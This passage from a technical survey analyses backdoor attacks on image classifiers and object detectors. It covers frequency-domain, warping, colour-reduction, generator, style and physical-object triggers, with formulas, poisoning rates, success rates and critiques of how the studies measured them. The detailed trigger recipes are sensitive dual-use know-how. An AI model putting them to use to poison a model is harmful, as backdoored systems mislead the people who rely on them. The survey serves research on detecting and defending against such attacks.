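Wang and colleagues used this to make a much fainter trigger, FTrojan. They convert the image from red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels, because people are less sensitive to changes in colour than in brightness. They divide the colour channels into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and apply the DCT to each block. Then they add a fixed amount to two coefficients in each block, one at a middle frequency and one at the highest, and reverse the DCT and the colour conversion.

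For small images, attackers usually add 30 to a coefficient. With the standard scaling of the DCT, adding 30 to one coefficient changes no value in a colour channel by more than 1.9 levels. The attacker chooses the trigger in the frequency domain, but it is still a fixed pattern of pixels. As Wang and colleagues point out, an attacker can calculate the pattern once and add it to every image without repeating the transform.

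With 5% of the training images poisoned, FTrojan succeeded on 99.25% to 99.97% of images across five datasets. (Wang and colleagues state an average of 98.78%, but this matches the average over all the variants they tested.) Wang and colleagues also compared it with earlier attacks:

| Attack | ASR, road signs | PSNR, road signs | ASR, CIFAR-10 | PSNR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 84.98% | 24.9 dB | 94.80% | 23.8 dB |
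| Sinusoidal stripes | 92.56% | 25.3 dB | 95.76% | 25.2 dB |
| Refool | 56.52% | 19.1 dB | 73.20% | 17.3 dB |
| FTrojan | 99.25% | 40.9 dB | 99.97% | 40.9 dB |

A PSNR of 40.9 dB means that pixel values typically change by about 2.3 levels out of 255, so FTrojan's trigger is much fainter than the others. It is less certain that FTrojan also has the highest success rate, because its inventors ran the comparison and chose the network. Tajalli and colleagues, who used a larger network, measured a 100% success rate for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 even with 0.3% of the images poisoned. Their 2026 comparison doesn't include stripes, reflections or FTrojan, so it doesn't show how these three would rank today.

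When Wang and colleagues changed a single coefficient at a fairly low frequency, the attack succeeded on 13.72% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99.94% for a coefficient near the highest frequency. Natural images have large coefficients at low frequencies, so a small addition there is probably hard for the network to distinguish from ordinary variation. High frequencies are closer to the spare directions in Manoj and Blum's theory, because clean images contain little at those frequencies.

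A blur or another filter that removes high frequencies can erase a trigger at those frequencies, so Wang and colleagues also use a middle frequency. Their clean-label version needed a stronger change of 50 and succeeded on 97.69% of CIFAR-10 images.

### Traces in the frequency domain

Natural images contain little high-frequency content, which makes high frequencies useful to the attacker but also makes a trigger there easier to detect. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng and colleagues (2021) compared the average DCT coefficients of clean images with those of images containing various triggers. Many triggers that looked inconspicuous in the images left clear traces at high frequencies, across different datasets and image sizes. A detector based on these traces had a detection rate of 98.50%.

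Patches and random noise leave high-frequency traces because a patch has sharp edges and noise jumps from one pixel to the next. Reducing the opacity of a noise pattern weakens these traces, but they can still stand out because the image contains little else at those frequencies.

*A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) reports that FTrojan's trigger is also visible in the frequency domain, even though the attack works there. This is unsurprising because FTrojan raises the same two coefficients in every block. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that it evaded or weakened several defences they had designed for the frequency domain, so a trigger that people can see in a plot of the coefficients may still get past a particular automated defence.

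Zeng and colleagues also showed that an attacker could avoid these traces by filtering high frequencies out of the trigger, which leaves a smooth pattern whose values change gradually from pixel to pixel. The poor results for low frequencies in Wang and colleagues' test don't rule out smooth triggers, because that test changed only one coefficient by a small amount, while a smooth pattern can use many. Yu and colleagues' 2026 collection includes models with a low-frequency trigger, and most of its backdoored models have success rates above 90%, though the poisoning rate was fairly high at 10%.

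### Different triggers in training and at inference

As with Adap-Patch, an attacker can use a fainter trigger in training than at inference. Developers may examine training images at length before using them, but perhaps nobody looks at the images a deployed system classifies automatically. The stronger trigger often works because it moves the image further in the same direction in feature space. Chen and colleagues' noise and Barni and colleagues' ramp both became more effective when made stronger at inference.

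Newer attacks do the same. Adap-Blend is a version of Blend designed to keep poisoned images close to clean ones in feature space, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack with a computed pattern. Tajalli and colleagues measured both stages on Imagenette:

| Attack and stage | Largest change, share of full range | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend, training | 15% | 25.4 dB | 0.077 |
| Adap-Blend, inference | 20% | 19.9 dB | 0.203 |
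| Narcissus, training | 6% | 24.2 dB | 0.113 |
| Narcissus, inference | 19% | 15.0 dB | 0.428 |

For Narcissus, the largest change is three times as big at inference as in training, and the mean squared error is about eight times as big. For Adap-Blend, the largest change in training is about three quarters of the largest change at inference, but the average change in training is only 37.5% of the average at inference. This fits a training pattern that covers about half of each image at three quarters of the strength used at inference.

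A trigger can be much more visible at inference than in training. On Tiny ImageNet, Narcissus had a PSNR of 19.2 dB in training and 10.4 dB at inference, where pixel values typically changed by about 30% of the full range, a clearly visible change.

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) keep the trigger, a visible patch, out of the poisoned training images. They slightly change the pixels of a correctly labelled image of the target class until its feature vector is close to that of a patched image from another class. The poisoned image still looks like the target class, but training on it teaches the model to associate the patch's features with the target label. The attacker adds the patch to an input only at inference.

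Judging visibility from the training data alone gives a PSNR about 9 dB too high for Narcissus and misses a hidden trigger completely. Developers who find nothing odd in the training set therefore still have reason to check the inputs the trained model receives. Researchers who call a trigger invisible should measure it in both the training images and those inputs, at the strengths that produced the reported success rate.

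## Changes that depend on the image

A trigger function can process an image, as a photo editor does when it sharpens a picture, instead of adding a pattern to it. The attacker performs the same operation every time, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image, so subtracting the changes found in one triggered image won't clean another. A model can still learn the trigger if the operation leaves something recognisable in every image, such as edges that bend in the same places.

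### Warping

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, move the contents of an image very slightly, as if somebody had printed it on rubber and stretched it. Each pixel of the triggered image takes its value from a nearby point in the original:

$$T(x)(i,j) = x(i + a_{ij},\; j + b_{ij})$$

The displacements $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ make up the warping field. To create the field, the attacker draws random displacements for a grid of 4 by 4 control points, scales them to an average size of half a pixel, and smoothly fills in the displacements for the remaining pixels. The attacker uses the same field for every image. Nguyen and Tran avoid simple shifts and rotations because moving a camera can produce them too, so a triggered image would look like a clean photograph from another angle.

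The nearby point usually falls between pixels, so the computer takes a weighted average of the pixels around it. Suppose a row contains the values 100, 100, 200 and 200, and the field samples half a pixel to the right. The second pixel, just before the edge, becomes the average of 100 and 200, which is 150. The first becomes the average of 100 and 100, so it doesn't change. In general, sampling a fraction $b$ of a pixel to the right changes pixel $j$ by

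$$b\,(x_{j+1} - x_j)$$

The change is therefore large at strong edges and zero in flat areas. On a completely plain image the trigger would disappear.

Ordinary data poisoning gave WaNet a high success rate, but the model had learned an easier cue than the warp. Nguyen and Tran ran a program that looks for the smallest patch able to move images into a class, and it found a few scattered points. They concluded that the model was responding to individual pixels that the warping happened to alter. To prevent this, they added a "noise mode" to the training. If $W(x, M)$ is the image $x$ warped by the field $M$, each training image randomly takes one of three forms:

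$$(x, y) \mapsto \begin{cases} (x,\, y) & \text{with probability } 0.7 \\ (W(x, M),\, t) & \text{with probability } 0.1 \\ (W(x, M + \text{noise}),\, y) & \text{with probability } 0.2 \end{cases}$$

The third form adds fresh random displacements to the field and keeps the correct label, so treating any slightly distorted image as triggered causes errors in training. On CIFAR-10, the trained model had an attack success rate of 99.55% and a clean accuracy of 94.15%. It also classified 93.55% of the images with noisy warps correctly, and the patch search no longer found an unusually small pattern.

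This shows that the model doesn't respond to every distortion, but it may not have learned the attacker's exact warping field. The noise is independent at each pixel, which makes the noisy warps rougher than the attacker's smooth one. A model that had only learned to tell smooth warps from rough ones could therefore pass the same test. Testing the trained model on a different smooth field would show whether it had learned the exact field.

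In a human inspection test, 40 people who knew how the trigger worked judged whether images of road signs were original or warped. They were wrong about 38.6% of the warped signs and 17.4% of the originals. Their overall error rate was 28.0%, and with 2,000 answers, the difference from the 50% expected from guessing is very unlikely to be chance. The warp was therefore hard to see in this test, but not imperceptible. Some people evidently noticed that a round sign wasn't quite round or that a straight edge curved a little.

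### Fewer colours

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, leave every edge where it is and reduce the number of colours instead, because people are insensitive to small changes in colour depth. An ordinary image has 256 possible values in each colour channel. By default, the attack rounds each value $v$ to the nearest of 32 evenly spaced levels:

$$T(v) = \frac{255}{31}\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{31\,v}{255}\right)$$

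The levels are about 8.2 apart, so rounding changes a value by at most about 4.1. A value of 102 falls to 98.7, while 103 rises to 106.9. Rounding can therefore change neighbouring pixels of almost the same colour in opposite directions, and the pattern of changes differs from picture to picture. Adding one picture's changes to another wouldn't work as a trigger in the same way, because the second picture would still have many values between the levels.

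The triggered images all use only 32 values in each channel. People may not notice this, but a script could detect it by counting the values. The rule is also easy to guess, because an 8-bit channel has only seven smaller whole-number colour depths. A tester who suspects this attack can try them all, whereas a WaNet field depends on 32 random numbers.

Rounding can make a smooth surface look unnatural. A sky that brightens gradually from 90 to 110 would turn into three flat bands with visible borders. Wang and colleagues avoid this with dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to neighbours that the program hasn't processed yet. In a plain area with the value 103, rounding alone would turn every pixel into 107. With dithering, the first pixel becomes 107, the program lowers its neighbours to compensate, and some of them then round to 99. The area becomes a fine mixture of the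 two levels in roughly equal shares. An individual value may move further than it would under plain rounding, but the area's average stays close to 103.

Wang and colleagues report that ordinary training did not converge easily on such small changes, so they also modified the training procedure. They generate adversarial examples that push images towards the target class and use them as counterexamples, which teaches the model to ignore other small changes and respond only to the reduced colours. WaNet's noise mode has much the same purpose. The attack success rate was between 99.79% and 99.99% on four datasets, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. However, Tajalli and colleagues measured a success rate of 69.5% when only 2% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned.

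Wang and colleagues also repeated the WaNet inspection test with the same settings. The table gives the share of all images, original and triggered, that people misjudged in each study.

| Trigger | Nguyen and Tran | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Blended image | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Reflections | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| WaNet | 28.0% | 30.9% |
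| BppAttack | not tested | 49.4% |

The two studies agree closely on the five triggers they have in common, which makes both more believable. People did no better than guessing on BppAttack, but the images were small pictures of road signs. A large photograph of a clear sky would be a harder test for a trigger that removes colours.

### Triggers made by a generator

Warping and rounding are rules that the attacker can write down. Another approach is to train a second network, called a generator, to produce a trigger for each image. Nguyen and Tran did this before WaNet, in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020). Their generator $g$ looks at an image $x$ and returns a pattern $g(x)$. If $x \oplus p$ means the image $x$ with the pattern $p$ applied, training uses one of three losses for each image, chosen at random:

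$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x \oplus g(x)),\, t\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}\big(F(x \oplus g(x')),\, y\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}\big(F(x),\, y\big)$$

The first teaches the model to give the target class when an image carries its own pattern. The second applies the pattern of a different image $x'$ and asks for the correct label, so a copied trigger should fail. The third is ordinary training on clean images. A further loss keeps the generator from producing the same pattern for everything:

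$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert}{\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert}$$

If two images are 10 units apart and their patterns are 0.5 units apart, this loss is 20. Increasing the distance between the patterns to 5 units reduces the loss to 2.

These losses don't keep the pattern faint. When Abad and colleagues tested Input-Aware, it had an attack success rate of 88.32% on CIFAR-10 and 96.42% on Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-18 network, but its LPIPS scores were 0.236 and 0.591, compared with 0.007 and 0.026 for WaNet. Its SSIM was below 0.03 on both datasets, but that number should be treated with caution. Abad and colleagues also report an SSIM of only about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 images whose values had changed by at most 8 levels, while Tajalli and colleagues measured 0.934 for an attack that changed values by up to about 9, so the two teams probably calculated SSIM differently.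 Input-Aware is still clearly the most visible of the four triggers that Abad and colleagues compared.

Later generators had to hide their changes. ISSBA, which Li and co-authors published in 2021, borrows from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent. An encoder $E$ hides a short string $s$ in the image, and a decoder $D$ tries to read it back. In simplified form, the two networks train together to minimise

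$$\sum_x \Big[ d\big(E(x, s),\, x\big) + \lambda\, \ell\big(D(E(x, s)),\, s\big) \Big]$$

Here $d$ measures the visible change, $\ell$ measures errors in the recovered string, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The string can be the same for every image, but the encoder fits it into each image's texture, so the pixel changes differ. The attacker then uses the encoded images as poisoned training data. The classifier only has to detect that a string is present, so it doesn't need the decoder.

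In ISSBA, the trigger is finished before the classifier starts training. LIRA, by Doan and co-authors (2021), trains them together, so that the generator can look for changes the classifier finds easy to learn and the classifier can become more sensitive to those changes. Its objective is roughly

$$\min_{\Theta',\, g}\; \sum_x \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta'}(x),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta'}(x + g(x)),\, t\big) \Big] \quad \text{with } |g(x)| \le \varepsilon \text{ at every pixel}$$

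The first term preserves clean accuracy, the second plants the backdoor, and the limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small. Wang and colleagues accept that ISSBA and LIRA are imperceptible and input-dependent, but object that the attacker has to train an extra network and that the attack depends on how well that training goes.

DFST, by Cheng and co-authors (2021), changes the style of a picture. It uses CycleGAN, a method that learns to convert images from one style to another, for instance from daylight to evening light, without needing matching pairs of pictures. One network $G$ applies the new style and another, $H$, removes it. For $G$, the training objective is approximately

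$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}(G) + \lambda\, \lVert H(G(x)) - x \rVert_1$$

The first term is small when another network can't tell the converted pictures from real ones in the new style. The second requires the conversion to be reversible, which stops $G$ from replacing a cat with an unrelated evening scene.

DFST makes large changes to images. Tajalli and colleagues measured a PSNR of 14.0 dB on CIFAR-10, which means that pixel values typically changed by about 50 levels. Wang and colleagues call its trigger obvious to human inspectors. It could still be non-obvious in the sense used here, because a person who sees only a picture in evening light may have no reason to find it suspicious. The large change is also easy for a model to learn. With 0.3% of the images poisoned, DFST succeeded on at least 99.7% of images in each of Tajalli and colleagues' four datasets.

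### Different pixels, similar features

Researchers often call these triggers "sample-specific" or "unique" to each image. Input-Aware is the clearest example, because its training requires that one image's pattern fail to activate the backdoor on another image. Abad and colleagues argue, with good reason, that a trigger can be unique in pixels but not in feature space.

One reason the shifts overlap is that any trigger that makes the model label cats as "airplane" has to raise the airplane score above the cat score in the last layer. All successful shifts of cat pictures therefore point partly in the same direction. As with ordinary adversarial examples, this overlap doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because the shifts could differ in hundreds of other directions.

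Silhouette scores, which are high when triggered images are well separated from clean ones, give some stronger evidence. These are Tajalli and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned:

| Attack | Trigger | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | fixed patch | 25.8 | 0.004 | 0.507 |
| WaNet | warping | 31.5 | 0.004 | 0.382 |
| BppAttack | fewer colours | 40.5 | 0.0002 | 0.500 |
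| DFST | style | 14.0 | 0.165 | 0.519 |

BppAttack and DFST change every image differently, yet their triggered images are about as tightly grouped as images that all carry the same patch. WaNet's are more loosely grouped because they form subgroups by original class, so a warped image of a cat still lies closer to other warped cats than to warped trucks. Tajalli and colleagues scored the grouping on a two-dimensional map of the features, which doesn't preserve distances exactly, so small differences between the scores mean little.

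Some attackers make the features similar on purpose. Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, attack encoders, networks that turn images into feature vectors for other people's classifiers to use. A generator produces a separate pattern $g(x)$ for each image, while the training of the encoder $f'$ rewards a high value of

$$\cos\big(f'(x + g(x)),\; z_{\text{target}}\big)$$

The vector $z_{\text{target}}$ combines the features of several reference images from the target class. The trigger pattern differs from image to image, but training moves the features of all the triggered images towards this vector. Other terms in the loss keep the changes hard to see and make the features of the triggered images, as a group, resemble those of clean images.

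The evidence on Input-Aware is less clear. Abad and colleagues tested for a single backdoor direction only with the BadNets patch, but their search for new alternative triggers after retraining included Input-Aware. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the search reached the target class on 10.39% of images with a ResNet-18 network and 75.71% with a VGG-19 network. The ResNet-18 figure is about chance and would fit a backdoor that is hard to reach without the right pattern, but the VGG-19 figure wouldn't. Measuring the angles between the feature shifts of many images would be a more direct test.

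Even if those angles turned out to be small, a pattern copied to another image could still fail. The early layers may check whether a pattern belongs to its image and pass only the result to the later layers. The digital-signature backdoor works like this, since every valid signature has the same effect. Using a different pattern for each image makes a captured trigger harder to reuse, but a defender who can read the model's features could still find what the triggered images have in common.

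### Why WaNet's results differ

Two studies from 2026 give very different success rates for WaNet on CIFAR-10. Both use ResNet-18, a standard network.

| | Nguyen and Tran | Abad and colleagues | Tajalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.55% | 60.29% | 98.5% |
| Clean accuracy | 94.15% | 78.90% | 93.4% |
| Share of images poisoned | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Length of training | until convergence | up to 20 passes | 200 passes |
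| Noise mode or similar | yes | none described | available in the code |

The amount of poison can't explain the gap. Tajalli and colleagues poisoned half as many images as Abad and colleagues, and still had a success rate of 95.3% when they poisoned only 2%. The warp settings don't explain it either, because Abad and colleagues used the same grid size and strength as the original attack. The network is also an unlikely cause, since their VGG-19 model reached only 63.80%.

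Chance could account for part of it. Tajalli and colleagues retrained their WaNet model with five random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices. The attack success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, although it varied by less than 0.5 percentage points for BadNets, Blend and BppAttack. One unlucky WaNet run could therefore give a figure close to 60%. But all six of Abad and colleagues' WaNet models, on three datasets and two networks, had success rates between 53.91% and 86.82%. Two of Tajalli and colleagues' five seeds gave a weaker backdoor, and if six independent runs each had the same two-in-five chance, all six would be weak less than 1% of the time.

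The training procedure is the more likely reason. Abad and colleagues started with networks trained on ImageNet and adapted them for at most 20 passes through the data, stopping early if accuracy on clean validation data no longer improved. Training could therefore end before the model had learned a difficult trigger. Tajalli and colleagues trained from random weights for 200 passes, and their models were also much better at the ordinary task.

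The two teams also seem to have applied the warp at different times. Abad and colleagues describe warping and relabelling a selected set of images, then training as usual. Tajalli and colleagues used code from BackdoorBench, an open collection of attacks and defences. According to its *attack.Wanet* documentation, the code warps a share of each batch during training and has a setting for "cross" samples, which appear to correspond to noise mode. If the batches change with every pass, each image appears warped in about 10 of the 200 passes and mostly unwarped in the rest. The model is then trained on the same cat labelled "airplane" with the warp and "cat" without it, so only the warp can explain the difference. With a fixed set, a model could memorise some of the altered images or treat them as labelling mistakes, which Nguyen and Tran suggest happens when the warp is too weak.

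The lack of noise mode is probably not the main cause by itself, because Nguyen and Tran's models reached a similar success rate without it. An experiment could separate the remaining explanations by training Abad and colleagues' networks for 200 passes, once with a fixed set of warped images and once with a new selection in every pass, using several seeds for each version.

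## Objects as triggers, and what cameras and compression do to them

An attacker who edits an image file can set the exact value of every pixel, but one who puts an object in front of a camera has much less control, because the camera and image-processing software change the picture before the model receives it. These changes can erase a faint pattern, but a mug or a pair of sunglasses usually remains recognisable.

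### From the scene to the model

The first changes come from the scene. Moving a surface from shade to sunlight changes its brightness by far more than the two or three levels a faint trigger adds, and an ordinary printer may not reproduce differences that small. Lighting and viewing angle also change how an object looks, but most of its edges and colours remain.

The lens determines how large the trigger appears. If an object has width $W$ and is at distance $D$, and the camera's focal length is $f$ pixels, the object's width in the image is about

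$$w = \frac{fW}{D}$$

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 9 cm wide mug is 90 pixels wide at 1 metre and 9 pixels wide at 10 metres. Poor focus or movement also blurs the image, which can erase a high-frequency trigger.

The sensor then adds random noise, but a faint pattern can survive it. Suppose a pattern raises or lowers each of 1,024 pixels by 2 levels, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. No single pixel reveals the pattern, but averaging over all 1,024 shrinks the noise to $5/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.16$, so a model that has learned the pattern could still detect it. Shifting the picture by a few pixels can do more damage, because the pattern's ups and downs no longer line up with what the model learned.

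Many cameras and websites save pictures as JPEG files. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, computes the DCT coefficients $c$ of each block, and rounds each one to a multiple of a step size $q$:

$$\hat c = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

JPEG's rounding steps are generally larger for high frequencies, where people notice errors least. If a trigger adds 30 to a coefficient that was zero, a step of 100 rounds it back to zero and erases the trigger, while a step of 25 keeps it as 25. A large object might have a low-frequency coefficient of 300, which a step of 16 rounds to 304. Many JPEG files also store colour at half the resolution of brightness, which would remove most of the highest-frequency part of FTrojan's trigger.

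Next, the software shrinks the picture to the size the model expects. Reducing a photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 by 224 combines about 239 pixels into each new one. If the software averages them, a single white pixel on a black background becomes a pixel with a value of about 1 out of 255. A sticker that covers a tenth of the picture's width still covers a tenth afterwards.

The last step, normalisation, usually subtracts a fixed number from every value and divides by another. This scales the trigger and the rest of the picture by the same factor, so it doesn't remove the trigger.

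These examples are calculations, not tests of backdoored models. A strong enough pattern can survive mild compression. An attacker who edits the file after the camera has saved it avoids the effects of the scene, lens and sensor on the trigger, but later compression or resizing can still alter it.

### Moving, darkening and shrinking a patch

In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) measured how closely a patch has to match the one in the training data. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to respond to a black and grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% with the square in its original place, but fell below 50% when they moved it two or three pixels. Brightening the grey parts made little difference, but darkening them also reduced the ASR sharply, perhaps because it removed the contrast with the black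 parts.

The researchers also shrank whole images by a few pixels and filled the gap with a black border, which moved the trigger by a random amount. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for a ResNet-34 network.

| Trigger | Original image | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Blended image | 100% | 18.2% | 1.8% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points at 4 pixels, so the model could still recognise the pictures. Defenders can make such changes on purpose, and taking a picture with a camera also causes them.

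An attacker can prepare for this by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training. When Li and colleagues did so, the ASR at 4 pixels rose to 100% for the patch and 99.5% for the blended image. They then printed some of the triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The model trained with random changes gave the target label for every photograph, while the ordinary BadNets model failed. The paper doesn't say how many photographs there were, so this test shows that the attack can work on photographs but doesn't establish a success rate.

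The Post-it note in the original BadNets experiment worked without any such preparation. The model was a detector trained on pictures that showed signs at many sizes and positions. The patch varied along with the signs, which probably had the same effect as the random changes.

### Objects worn on the face

The largest early test of everyday objects used face recognition. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed 10 volunteers indoors and outdoors with a phone. They took 535 ordinary pictures and 2,670 in which the volunteers wore one of seven triggers. For each trigger, they gave some of the pictures the target person's name and retrained the last layers of networks that already recognised faces. These are the success rates when poisoned pictures made up 25% of the training set:

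| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

The clean models scored 10%, probably because one of the ten volunteers in the test pictures was the target person. Without pictures of that person, the earrings' score would drop from 69% to about 66%.

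Wenger and colleagues investigated why earrings did so badly. Size was an unlikely reason because the tattoos were about as small and worked better. A map of the image regions that influenced the model's answer showed that the model relied on the middle of the face. The researchers then moved the objects digitally and trained new VGG16 models. The attack success rate rose to 99% with the earring on the face. With the objects on the neck, it fell to 81% for the sunglasses and 72% for the bandana.

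With the sunglasses on the neck, DenseNet's ASR was 100%, but its clean accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. For the bandana, clean accuracy fell from 94% to 64%. Wenger and colleagues think a model that can't use the object learns to associate faces in the poisoned pictures with the target name instead. It then gives that name to people who aren't wearing anything unusual. A high ASR in such a model partly reflects a broken classifier, much like the one that labels every sign "speed limit".

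The researchers also added blur, JPEG compression and noise to the test pictures. Sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects, kept a high ASR even when the damage noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary faces. For some smaller objects, ASR and clean accuracy fell together. This still favours the attacker, because a picture too poor for the trigger to work is also too poor for the system to recognise people reliably. In a separate test on stills from phone videos filmed in a new setting, the bandana trigger worked 95% of the time.

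### Real photographs, pasted pictures and correct labels

Pasting pictures of sunglasses onto existing portraits takes less effort than photographing volunteers. Wenger and colleagues found that models trained on pasted sunglasses and bandanas responded about equally well to the real ones. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) found much poorer results for pasted objects.

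They photographed 10 volunteers wearing various objects and added pictures of 90 public figures, so the face classifier had 100 people to tell apart. They also photographed cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book, for a classifier of 46 animal species. The cats are a harder test because the object can be any of many sizes and appear anywhere in the picture, though the paper doesn't group its results by distance or angle.

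Their own attack, CLPBA, puts no object into the training data and changes no labels. The attacker makes small changes to 10% of the target class's pictures. The most successful version chooses them to minimise

$$1 - \cos\big(g_{\text{altered}},\; g_{\text{object}}\big)$$

Here $g_{\text{object}}$ is the direction the model's weights would move if it trained on mislabelled photographs of the object, and $g_{\text{altered}}$ is the direction they move when it trains on the altered pictures. If the two directions align, altered pictures of koalas labelled "koala" can train the model to classify a cat with a tennis ball as a koala. The table compares this method with using mislabelled pictures when the victim retrains the whole network. Each attack poisoned at most 0.3% of the training set, or about 30 images.

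| Object | Pasted object, wrong label | Real photograph, wrong label | CLPBA, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 17.3% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 26.6% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Phone | 1.2% | 56.4% | 61.5% |

Each figure is the share of pictures of one source class with the object, such as cats with a phone, that the model assigned to one target class. CLPBA beat the mislabelled photographs on the animal task, a result Dao and colleagues emphasise, but the margins are small for averages of three runs, and for the tennis ball the margin is smaller than the variation between runs. The test also included the photographs the attacker had used to compute the changes, which may have raised CLPBA's figures.

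CLPBA also depends on knowing the victim's network. Changes computed for ResNet18 succeeded 81.5% of the time on that network and at most 0.4% of the time on three others. Computing the changes on all four networks together raised the rates to between 37% and 94%.

Two differences may explain why pasted sunglasses worked for Wenger and colleagues but not for Dao and colleagues. Wenger and colleagues tried poisoning rates of up to 40%, over a hundred times higher, and retrained only the last layers. Dao and colleagues' pasted sunglasses did much better, at 72.7%, when the victim retrained only the final classifier, presumably because the fixed layers had already learned to represent pasted and real sunglasses in similar ways. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (2023) proposes another way to avoid the photography, by having an image generator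 blend a suitable object into each training picture.

### Counting success in object detection

A classifier gives one answer for each image, so if it answers "speed limit", it hasn't answered "stop". An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and two boxes can cover the same object. The usual measure of how well two boxes $A$ and $B$ match is intersection over union:

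$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{\text{area of } A \cap B}{\text{area of } A \cup B}$$

Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Researchers commonly require an IoU of at least 0.5 to count a box as matching an object. A misclassification attack succeeds if a box of the target class matches the object, and a disappearance attack succeeds if no box of the correct class matches it.

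Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that the first of these measures can count an attack as successful even though the detector still finds the real object. If a car's detector reports both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign in the same place, the car may still stop. They therefore also report the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their correct class. They put the trigger on one object at a time and judge each object separately. A drop in the detector's overall accuracy wouldn't show that objects had disappeared, because duplicate or badly placed boxes can also lower it.

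Their attack requires control of the training. For every box that matches a triggered object, it adds a penalty

$$-\log\big[1 - \sigma(z - \tau)\big], \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $z$ is the score for the correct class and $\tau$ is a threshold. The penalty is 5.0 if the score is 5 above the threshold and less than 0.01 if it is 5 below, so training pushes the correct class down whenever the trigger is present.

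Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on street pictures with a blue square pasted at random positions on traffic signs, then tested them on photographs of signs with a real blue square. With the Faster R-CNN detector, an older attack called BadDet had an ASR of 97.75% and BadDet+ had 85.77%, but the TDR was 99.54% for BadDet and 28.77% for BadDet+. From these figures, we can work out that BadDet completely replaced the correct class on fewer than 1% of signs, while BadDet+ did so on between 57% and 71%. On YOLOv5, however, BadDet did better on both measures.

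BadDet+ hid 84% to 92% of signs with pasted squares, depending on the detector, but only 62% to 77% of signs photographed with real squares. The main results don't give the share of these signs that a clean detector would miss, so some of the misses may be ordinary errors. They also group the photographs by the square's position on the sign, not by distance or angle.

### A mug and an umbrella

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) try to make one object work as a trigger anywhere in the picture. They photographed a mug from several viewpoints and pasted it at random sizes and positions into training pictures from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. To test the backdoor, they pasted the mug into other COCO pictures at points 50 pixels apart and averaged the success rates.

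In the attack meant to turn every object into a "person", a 50-pixel mug succeeded on 84.72% of pictures when placed in the top left corner and 82.60% on average across all positions. An ordinary patch trained only in that corner fell from 85.23% to 4.45%. In an earlier test with a fixed patch, Liu and colleagues trained a detector with a trigger 50 pixels wide and then resized the trigger. The attack success rate fell from 87% to below 10% when the trigger was 10 pixels wide, as it would look from five times as far away. They attribute the failure of tiny triggers to the detector's downsampling, which discards fine detail much as a camera does.

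DETOUR's tests vary the mug's position, size and viewpoint, but the mug is pasted in digitally, so they leave out the effects of lighting, focus and sensor noise. Its misclassification formula counts a picture as a success if at least one object gets the target label. If the attack changed each object independently only 20% of the time, a picture with ten objects would still count as a success 89% of the time. Its misclassification figures therefore aren't comparable with those of BadDet+, which scores every object separately.

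Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, use a spatial relation between two objects as the trigger. Their example is a person under an umbrella, which they define by the positions of the two boxes. If $p$ is the person, $u$ the umbrella, and $y$ increases downwards, the trigger is present when

$$y_u^{\text{top}} < y_p^{\text{top}} < y_u^{\text{bottom}}, \qquad x_u^{\text{left}} < x_p^{\text{left}}, \qquad x_p^{\text{right}} < x_u^{\text{right}}$$

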